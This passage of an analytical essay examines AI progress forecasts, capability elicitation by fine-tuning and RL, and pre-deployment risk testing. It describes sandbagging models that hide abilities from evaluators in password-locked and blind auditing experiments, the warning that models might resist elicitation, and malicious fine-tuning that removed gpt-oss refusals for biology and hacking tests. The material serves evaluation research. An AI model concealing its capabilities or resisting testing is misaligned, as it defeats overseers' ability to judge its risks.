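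RL and AI assistance are also hard to separate as causes. RL made models better at programming, and these models help build training environments and run experiments that improve the next round of RL. An analyst could credit the same gain to either cause, depending on where in this loop they start. AI assistance can also improve pretraining, so even a large effect from it would not show that RL adds new abilities.

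The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If large-scale RL caused a single step up in pace, the new pace should hold until something else changes. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should raise the pace again. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. By contrast, Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. AI assistance can double a company's pace even if each improvement leads to a smaller one next.

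According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the newer internal models are not. Adding the internal models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This somewhat favours a continuing acceleration, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. METR's estimate is also well above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to the same post.

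### Forecasts that depend on transfer

All of these measures consist largely of tasks that can be checked automatically, which are also the easiest tasks to use for RL. Most work that people want done can't be checked this way, so forecasters have to make an assumption about transfer, meaning how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

Ord expects little transfer, since he thinks RL produces narrow abilities. His forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027 rests on the rising cost of RL. The weaker the transfer, the worse the slowing would be, because developers would have to spread the same budget over many separate skills, whereas with strong transfer one expensive run could improve performance in many fields.

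In its February reply to Ord, Epoch AI observed that much of the effort since o1 and o3 had gone into applying RL to new domains rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and programming. Mathematics scores could therefore flatten because developers have shifted their spending to other domains, which makes Ord's forecast harder to test.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on much more transfer. Its *AI 2027* scenario describes AI systems automating AI research, and the group's leaders continued to forecast rapid progress in their 2026 updates. In the April update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, so the horizon would grow six- to eightfold in a year. Automated research would also require the ability to complete well-defined software tasks to carry over to choosing experiments, interpreting ambiguous results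 and correcting long projects that have gone wrong. That ability wouldn't have to carry over to law or politics, at least at first, because automated researchers could work on those later.

So far, the *AI 2027* scenario looks early or late depending on the measure. thezvi considers METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

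Naam's comparison is the best available evidence that transfer is weaker than the steepest forecasts assume, but it covers only a few months. Employees may also give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the speed-up. Both findings could be right, because a company can improve quickly on well-specified tasks while its staff still struggle to delegate the messy parts of research.

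The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that RL works well only when a task is both verifiable and "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. For example, a thousand agents can each get their own copy of a software project with a missing feature, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon's real website because Amazon would detect and block them.

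Patel uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary computer programs than at writing code, even though software can check whether an order went through. He also cites the shortage of good visual training data and the large amount of memory that video takes up. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies itself. No such copy exists for an election or a new company. If a business takes two years to pay off, a developer who wanted eight attempts, as in the baker example, would have to start eight businesses and wait two years. The developer still couldn't rerun them with one decision changed to learn which decision mattered.

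So Patel forecasts fast progress wherever someone can build a repeatable simulation and slow progress elsewhere, unless skills transfer between the two. He says whether they do is an open empirical question. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones as a hint that transfer is limited, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles at once, not whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones.

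In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that developers' purchases show how little transfer they expect. They pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which a system that could soon learn on the job wouldn't need. He also considered the reply that teaching a common skill once in training may simply be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. A developer could reasonably buy Excel environments even if it expected the model to work out Excel eventually, so the purchases are only weak evidence that developers expect little transfer.

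The purchases have grown. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that RL made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to developers, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Chetan Rane, who runs that part of the business, said that some generalisation happens but that it has "fundamental limitations". The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports a similar view from Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell specialised datasets. He argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into a graded exercise, because even when we can watch an expert do it well, we don't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Rane and Ho have direct experience of the problem, but they also sell something that would be worth less if models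 generalised well.

Researchers who train models are somewhat more optimistic. In Patel's panel discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that RL already produces some generalisation in practice. He thought it unlikely, though possible, that models would become extremely good at everything in a benchmark or training environment but stay weak elsewhere. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, described a repeating cycle: a new model impresses everyone, then users find where its judgement is poor. His account fits moderate transfer, where each round of training removes some weaknesses and the remaining ones hold back the whole project.

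### Predictions of an early plateau

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. When Yue and colleagues published their crossover result in 2025, some people who follow METR's trend wondered whether RL was close to its limit. If so, progress should have returned to something like its old pace of 6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that pace the best score would have reached about 155 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

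By 1 September, no other model on Epoch AI's list had beaten Fable 5, and the best score was almost 3 points below the trend line. That was still inside the 90% prediction interval, and o1's record had stood for longer before Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it. The unreleased Claude models in Kaplan's December data scored well above Fable 5 on Anthropic's own index, so the pause doesn't seem to have been the start of a plateau.

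Results outside the index were more striking. *AI #196*, thezvi's weekly newsletter from late November, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because mathematics in Lean is easy to check and repeat, both Patel and the sceptics of transfer would expect some of the fastest progress there. The same newsletter describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing, and the next issue, *AI #197*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. These are one blogger's impressions, but they match the uneven progress that weak transfer would produce. The Decoder also reports a stronger claim by the Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt, who is only about 40% confident in it, that models are becoming more specialised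 and in some areas worse.

Predictions that overall progress would flatten by 2026 were wrong. But continued progress doesn't show that RL expanded what models can do, or even that RL kept contributing as much as before. Base models improved too, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. In the illustrative scenario, if the contribution of base models rose from 6 to 12 points a year while that of RL fell from 8 to 2, the index would still rise by 14 points a year. A forecaster who tracked only the index might conclude that RL was contributing as much as ever.

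Mistaking one cause for the other would matter most in 2027, when Ord expects the slowing to become noticeable. If RL's contribution has already shrunk, progress now depends on pretraining continuing to improve at its new pace, whereas a setback in pretraining would slow progress less if RL is still adding as much as before. Developers could show which is true by publishing how much the same amount of RL adds to successive base models, using the same tests and answer-length limit.

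## Experiments on fine-tuning as a test for latent capabilities

Safety evaluators have only a few weeks before a model's release to assess dangerous tasks that it mostly fails, so they can't wait years to learn which forecast was right. If RL only sharpens existing abilities, competent fine-tuning of a copy of the model should bring out anything that later RL could. But evaluators need to know how often fine-tuning misses an ability that the model has. Experiments on ordinary models can't show how often this happens, because nobody has a full list of their latent abilities.

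Researchers avoid the problem by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly by default, and measure how much of the lost performance each elicitation method recovers.

### Password-locked models

Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the elicitation method has to reach that score without the password. If a locked model solves 50% of problems with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises the score without the password to 42% has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 80%.

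The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, which usually imitated a model with 1 billion. The four tasks were writing short programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The experimenters used separate problems for locking the model, elicitation and the final test.

Prompting recovered almost nothing. On the mathematics task, worked examples, two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions) and paraphrases of the password all failed. Only something very close to the exact password worked. Greenblatt and colleagues don't claim that this is strong evidence about prompting in general, since they built the models to test fine-tuning.

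Fine-tuning on correct answers worked far better. On the tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer is easy to memorise and gives very little information about what the tester wants.

Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered about as much performance in the other branches as demonstrations from all of them, and the effect even transferred between mathematics and programming. This mostly held when each subject had its own password. An evaluator who has good answers for only part of a dangerous field might therefore be able to elicit a model's capabilities in the rest of it, although there was an important exception in a later experiment.

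The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but well below its own hidden level, no matter how many answers it trained on. This suggests that testing a new model by fine-tuning it on its predecessor's answers, as Anthropic did in some of its tests of Claude 3, could underestimate what the new model can do.

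Good demonstrations can still be unsuitable for a particular model. When the task was to explain faulty programs, training on the reference explanations left a large gap, while training on explanations from the model's own unlocked version nearly closed it. The locked model apparently couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Evaluators don't normally have samples from the unlocked version.

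### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of RL that used only a right-or-wrong score. Expert iteration was one of the two most successful. In this method, the model writes one answer to each of 640 problems, the experimenters fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, and they repeat this 50 times.

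This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty programs, provided that the weak behaviour succeeded occasionally. RL did much worse on the mathematics task because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at it. When the locked model imitated a program that output random tokens, RL could not find good behaviour to reinforce.

This is the same search limit as in the mathematical arguments, but here we know the model had the ability all along. If a locked model is right 0.1% of the time, about half of the rounds of 640 answers contain no correct answer, and in those rounds the model trains on randomly chosen wrong ones. A failed RL run may therefore show only that the model never succeeded by default.

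Mediocre demonstrations can help RL start finding good answers. Fine-tuning on just 16 answers from a model of intermediate strength and then running RL often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone. The fine-tuning had to be brief because too much made the later RL less effective.

### A blind test

In those experiments, everyone knew which models were concealing capabilities, which an evaluator doesn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a more realistic test at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed their true capabilities during tests. A second team had to identify those two.

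Both sandbagging models started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and imitated one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Some models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The testers first spent 160 person-hours without training the models, mostly reading transcripts and trying prompts. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting misled them because it also improved the honest models' performance, and different prompts worked on different honest models. One of the honest models was just the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

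In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the testers could fine-tune. They trained four of the five models, each time on one transcript in which a stronger Claude model solved a task from the test. Cedar's scores rose above even its password level, and the testers identified it correctly. They also cleared one honest model, but they got the other three wrong. Two of those mistakes came from a lack of time. The testers never trained the Llama with the extra layers, and they never tried the method on the hacking exercises, where a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The third mistake was harder to avoid, because training also improved Baobab, an honest model, and they went on suspecting it:

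| Model and test | Gain with the password | Gain after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, hacking exercises | 13 points | about 35 points |
| Baobab (honest), hard science questions | nothing hidden | 10 points |
| Llama 8B (honest, for comparison), reasoning problems | nothing hidden | 10 points |

Part of the smaller gains may be due to luck, since the testers chose the training checkpoint that scored best on the test itself.

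Transfer between tasks looked strong in the earlier experiments but failed with Oak. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, whereas training Oak on reasoning problems raised its reasoning score by 7 points and did not improve its hacking. So a model that hides one narrow ability may keep hiding it unless the evaluator trains it on that specific task.

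Other methods did worse. Taylor and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on locked models in earlier experiments, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter and colleagues. This time it raised no scores and lowered many. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments succeeded because their training examples were much closer to the test questions. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved a sandbagging model, but it improved the same model almost as much when the model was given the password.

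They recommend that developers focus on removing any sandbagging by training on the test task, and worry less about proving it was there. That makes sense for estimating danger, since a developer who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score whether the model first scored low strategically or by accident. It wouldn't be enough for someone who wants to know whether the model was deceiving its testers.

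### Eliciting or teaching

A fine-tuned model that passes a test may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning. In one task in the blind test, models played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always made the same moves in reply. Training on a single demonstration raised most models to nearly 100%, because it taught them a winning sequence that they only had to repeat.

The result for Oak is less clear. The password unlocked 13 points, and one demonstration added about 35. The stronger model's transcript could have taught the skill behind the other 22 or so points. The original Llama model could also have had that ability already without showing it by default. In that case, the password missed part of the latent ability. The experiment was designed to have a known right answer, but that answer covers only the ability the experimenters hid.

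The training method alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or created it. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out, demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while RL with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model may only amplify behaviour it already had. Researchers have used a few controls instead.

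The most direct check is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. If 16 demonstrations raise the score of the model being tested by 40 points and that of the comparison model by 10, the training alone probably doesn't explain the 30-point difference. The honest models in the blind test served roughly this purpose. But an evaluator can't usually find a second model that is identical except for the ability in question. A smaller model is a poor substitute because it may also learn more slowly, which would make the larger model's gain look more like elicitation than it is.

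**Limiting what training can add.** Experimenters can also make the training too small to teach much. One correct solution can't contain a course in mathematics, so when a single demonstration restores a model's performance on thousands of different problems, most of the knowledge must have been there already. (For noughts and crosses against a predictable opponent, one demonstration does contain everything.)

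The same reasoning applies to the number of weights that training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how much of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version can be closed by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The relationship followed an S-shaped curve across several model families and kinds of task. The paper presents this as a possible way to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. That caution is appropriate, because a curve for a task the model already partly knows doesn't tell us how many parameters would indicate teaching.

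RL can improve a model's performance by changing very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by adjusting 13 parameters, which together take up 26 bytes, enough to store the alphabet once. That is too little space to hold a method for solving arithmetic problems, so the model must have had the method already. On harder mathematics tests, they recovered 90% of the improvement from RL while training a thousandth as many parameters as usual.

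Fine-tuning on demonstrations needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same performance, probably because demonstrations also train the model to copy their wording and style, while a reward for the right answer doesn't. So needing a large update doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model a new ability, because another method might have reached the same performance with a small one. An evaluator who restricts fine-tuning to a tiny update, to avoid teaching the model, may also miss an ability that RL could draw out.

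**Counting bits.** The most precise proposal measures how much useful information the model takes from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

excess description length = Σ ℓᵢ − n L

where n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, the sum is how much data someone would have to send to communicate all the training answers to a person with an identical copy of the model, who updates that copy along the way. Subtracting n L removes the part that remains unpredictable even after training. What is left is roughly the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

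For example, take two models that both start by guessing at random among four answers, a loss of 2 bits per question. Both train on 1,000 questions and end at a loss of 0.1 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 93%. The first model gets there after one question, so its excess description length is 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, so its excess description length is about 950 bits. Both have the same accuracy before and after training, but the first model behaves as if it already had the ability and only had to be shown what the test required, while the second seems to have learned the ability during training.

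One example can have a large effect because it can rule out many interpretations at once. A model asked for 2 + 2 might reasonably reply with 4, 2 × 2, or a remark that this is a simple addition problem. A single demonstration shows which kind of reply is correct. A skill with many separate parts, however, needs examples of every part. If a task involves 32 independent facts and each training example shows one at random, it takes about 130 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues expect learning in this case to speed up as the examples come close to covering everything, which doesn't happen when one example brings out the whole skill.

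They support this with theory and simple illustrations. The experiments are in a companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), which reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The pattern held across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked it to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Evaluators usually can't make this comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge.

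The measure has weaknesses that matter for safety tests. It depends on the training algorithm, so two laboratories could get different values for the same model and data. The model also absorbs information when it learns an answer format, which is why the researchers advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself. A low value doesn't always indicate a latent ability, because simple things take little information to teach. The winning moves in the noughts-and-crosses task, for example, would take only a few bits. Because the measure is an average, a dangerous skill that affects 1% of the questions contributes only about 1% of what it would contribute if it affected all of them. An evaluator would need to apply the measure to that skill alone.

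### Few bits and many attempts

"Elicitation" in this sense is broader than "sharpening". Picking one behaviour out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, so a few demonstrations could make a model routinely do something that it would otherwise do once in a million attempts. This change counts as elicitation when measured in bits but as expansion under the pass@k definition, because nobody would sample the base model a million times.

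This helps reconcile some of the earlier evidence. The 13-parameter result suggests that RL on familiar mathematics adds very little information, as we would expect from Ord's calculations. But a very small change to the weights can make every step of a long solution more reliable, so the base model might not have solved the same problems even with a few hundred attempts.

For an evaluator, the number of bits may be the more useful quantity. If a handful of examples can unlock a dangerous ability, someone with little money and expertise could do it, whatever we call the process. If it takes thousands of expert demonstrations, producing or obtaining them is a real barrier. Evaluators who report a success after fine-tuning should therefore report how many demonstrations it took, where they came from, and how much a weaker model gained from the same training.

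### How much a failed attempt shows

A failure to recover an ability through fine-tuning is harder to interpret, partly because abilities that researchers hide on purpose may differ from ones that are hidden naturally. Several features of the experiments suggest that locked abilities are easier to recover. The lock is a simple rule about whether a password is present. Before locking, the experimenters trained some of the models to be especially good at the hidden task, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to bring back. RL also had an advantage because the weak models had learned from strong answers and so at least attempted the tasks.

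Greenblatt and colleagues tested one part of this concern with tiny models (18 million parameters) that applied a series of simple functions to a list of numbers. Some models learned the full skill before fine-tuning added the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same level. This is somewhat reassuring because the number of demonstrations was still small, but the result comes from a toy task.

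Natural abilities could also be easier to recover. Many ordinary failures come from a confusing prompt or an unfamiliar format and can be fixed with a better prompt, whereas nearly every prompt failed on the locked models. In the blind test, one team was also trying to fool the other. The designs probably test prompting too harshly and fine-tuning too leniently, so I trust the ranking of the methods more than the success rates. Taylor and colleagues make no claim about rates either, because they had ten models across a practice game and the final game, and a single team of testers.

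The demonstrations are a bigger problem, because fine-tuning worked best with correct answers to the task being tested, and testers can't write those when the model is better at the task than they are. For open-ended work such as research, even a strong expert may not be able to write a good demonstration. Taylor and colleagues add that training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts may lower its score by disrupting the way it reasons. RL avoids both difficulties if somebody can judge the answers reliably, though judging a long research project or a laboratory protocol may take months. If nobody can, evaluators have to hope that training on tasks they can check will carry over to the task they're testing, which it didn't with Oak.

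Models might also resist elicitation by RL, as Taylor and colleagues warn, so a null result is not conclusive.

Evaluators can still make a null result more informative by running their usual procedure on a copy of the same model in which they have hidden a known ability of similar difficulty. If the procedure doesn't recover that ability, its failure on the dangerous task means little. If it does, the failure is stronger evidence that the model can't do the dangerous task, especially when the task is something like writing a short program, where good demonstrations exist and a machine can check the result. The evidence is much weaker for tasks the model does better than its testers, because they have no demonstrations to train it on and no easy way to recognise success.

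## Fine-tuned models in developers' pre-deployment tests

Before publishing the weights of its reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make its own copies of the model as dangerous as it could. It did this because, as its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains, a developer can't recall weights or add safeguards to them once people have downloaded them. Anyone with the hardware and skill can then train away the model's refusals or train it to be better at something harmful.

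Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the version the developer released. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model, their team there therefore fine-tuned it as an attacker might, which they call "malicious fine-tuning", and compared it with other models. The tuned model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk, and this contributed to the decision to release the original model.

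### What OpenAI trained the model to do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues tuned the model for biology and for cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far below the High threshold in that area and had already practised many software and research problems in its ordinary training, so they expected more fine-tuning to add little. That expectation is reasonable if RL mostly brings out abilities the model already has, but weaker if more practice adds new ones.

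OpenAI used a further round of RL to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, without hurting its general scores. It also used RL to train the model in the dangerous domain itself. For biology, OpenAI trained it on expert material with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking exercises with a command line. OpenAI used the same RL software as for its own reasoning models and kept the tuned weights private.

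The imagined attacker has technical skill, good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train a model of this quality from scratch. That inability must be largely due to limited expertise, because some attackers with seven-figure budgets could pay for the whole original run. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, which would cost about $4.2 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues don't give the size of their own runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the attacker's budget they tested.

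The models they compared had been through quite different amounts of elicitation:

| Model | How testers dealt with refusals | RL on the dangerous domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned gpt-oss-120b | Training | Yes |
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | Training for the biology tests; ordinary version for hacking, where it almost never refused | No |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking (open) | Jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling | No |

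The open models in the last row also mostly worked without a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get out of them. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over existing open models than it was, so it doesn't undermine their claim that the advance was small. But nobody knows the worst case for the other models, which were already public.

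### Biology

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.

| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' consensus answer, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two |
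| Repairing errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% for the stricter baseline, 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| Repairing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

The first row contains the largest change in the study. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, and after training it beat the expert baseline. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have recorded no ability. This is the clearest kind of elicitation gap, a failure that METR would call spurious, and it doesn't show whether RL can add new abilities.

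According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. They had also made extra training material for repairing protocols, where the model had been furthest behind the experts in early tests, but the model still didn't reach the expert level.

Wallace and colleagues found that the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and worse on their other biology tests. In OpenAI's model card, o3 scores higher on the multiple-choice questions too, perhaps because Wallace and colleagues used a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training rather than the released model. Differences this small mean little anyway. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

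SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. "Below o3" is a fair summary of OpenAI's internal tests, but it makes the gap sound wider than SecureBio's results suggest.

**More attempts.** Wallace and colleagues also tried to get more from the model by having it answer each multiple-choice question several times and taking the most common answer. This didn't help. But voting can only help on questions where the right answer is already the most common one. If a model picks the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make it more certain to be wrong, although 12 attempts would include the right answer 99% of the time. A flat voting curve is therefore compatible with a lot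 of room for sharpening. (Counting any correct attempt as a success would have been no better here, because on multiple-choice questions blind guessing soon finds the right answer.)

OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been cut in this way, the same training to stop refusals that they had given gpt-oss. The two models were about equally good at general tests and also at biology. An attacker therefore probably can't gain much just by training gpt-oss on more ordinary biology text.

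The comparison doesn't show what would happen if somebody put the hazardous documents back, and Wallace and colleagues list this among the ways they may have underestimated the danger. If pretraining sets the limit on RL, this is the most worrying item on their list. OpenAI's runs were almost entirely RL, so they didn't test what more pretraining would add.

### Hacking

OpenAI sorts the capture-the-flag hacking exercises into high-school, college and professional levels. Wallace and colleagues trained on the two easier levels and some unsorted exercises, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The score is pass@12, estimated from 16 attempts at each exercise.

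Training raised the professional score by less than the margin of error, leaving it 3 points below o3's. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the model on successful transcripts from a forerunner of o3, and having it propose several next actions and choose the best. Neither method added more than 4 points.

It is a little surprising that the transcripts didn't help, since a small model gained a great deal from a stronger one's answers in the earlier comparison of distillation with RL. One possible reason is that another model's transcripts disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, as Taylor and colleagues warned. Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent that by having gpt-oss reword the transcripts first, but the results were no better. Another possible reason is that the transcripts came from exercises easier than the professional ones.

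In the harder test, models had to carry out a complete multi-step attack in each of five simulated networks. No model completed any of the attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues mention some success when the models received hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none even with hints.

OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, which is too few for zero successes to be conclusive. If that means 30 per network, seeing no successes is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a success rate of up to 9.5% on any one network, and an attacker with a 9.5% success rate and 12 attempts would get in 70% of the time. The results with hints are more informative than the number of trials. A hint gives the model a rough plan, so a model that fails even with one probably can't do some of the individual steps reliably. Testing with hints is close to testing each step separately, which the experiments on chains of puzzles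 support, although a hint doesn't show which step is the problem.

Wallace and colleagues say training helped so little partly because the original model had never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser was also almost useless, since the tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. They found that in its failed attempts, the model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches. Few failures came from a lack of security knowledge.

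They aren't surprised that training on hacking exercises didn't fix the model's poor time management and tendency to give up early, because it had already had a lot of general training in using tools. But the result becomes less reassuring over time, because developers try to remove these weaknesses from every agent they sell. A better general training method would improve the model's hacking even if it included no hacking exercises, and a training run devoted to hacking can't measure that improvement.

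### How close the run came to the model's limit

If RL only sharpens abilities the model already has, a strong training run should come close to the most that anyone could get from the model. OpenAI's run was strong compared with what most outsiders could manage, but an estimate in the same paper suggests that it fell well short of that maximum for hacking.

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how many attempts an attacker would need, so they fitted a curve to the model's results on professional exercises:

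pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. When α = 1, the attempts are independent and this is the ordinary pass@k formula, expressed as a percentage. When α is smaller, each further attempt adds less. For example, if p is 0.2, a 75% score takes seven independent attempts, but about 367 attempts if α = 0.31. These values of p and α are only illustrations, but their fit does give 367 attempts for 75%.

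On the sharpening view, a fully trained model should solve on its first attempt roughly what it could previously solve in several hundred. That would be about 75% of the exercises here, but the tuned model solved fewer even with 12 attempts at each. By that standard, the model had abilities that the training run didn't bring out.

The estimate is rough. The fit extrapolates from a modest number of attempts, and according to a caption elsewhere in the paper, it would take hundreds of attempts just to reach 50%, which OpenAI treats as professional human level. The interpretation of α also matters, because attempts at each exercise could be fully independent if the exercises differed in difficulty. For example, if the model had a 1 in 3 chance per attempt on 60% of the exercises and a 1 in 780 chance on the rest, it would average 20% with one attempt and 75% with 367.

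In that case, the model would rarely succeed at the harder exercises during a short run, so training would have few successes to reinforce. A longer run, or one that allowed more attempts per problem, could make the model solve them reliably. The size of the training budget therefore matters to an evaluator even if RL never adds a new ability.

An attacker can also skip the training and make the 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues consider this feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, where failed attempts use only computation. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

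For biology, the sharpening view supports OpenAI's conclusion better. The tests use short questions, the training material was similar to the hardest of them, and the model still scored below the experts. But Wallace and colleagues don't report trying the same training on a copy of the model with a deliberately hidden skill, so we can't tell whether the model lacked the skill to repair protocols or the training failed to draw it out.

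### If more training adds abilities

If RL can expand what a model does, the result applies only to the budget, data and methods that OpenAI had in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and had gaps. It included many cryptography exercises but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having one agent delegate work to others.

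OpenAI also trained the model on college-level exercises and tested it on professional ones and whole networks, without a long sequence of steadily harder tasks in between. In the controlled experiments on artificial word problems, RL expanded what a model could do when the training problems were just beyond what it could already solve. An attacker with more time than OpenAI had before launching the model could build a sequence of steadily harder tasks.

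A fixed budget also buys about four times as much effective computation each year because of better algorithms and hardware, according to the estimate discussed with Ord's forecasts. A million dollars spent on gpt-oss-120b a year after its release would therefore buy about as much effective computation as four million dollars did at the time of the test. OpenAI can't reduce the model's abilities in the meantime.

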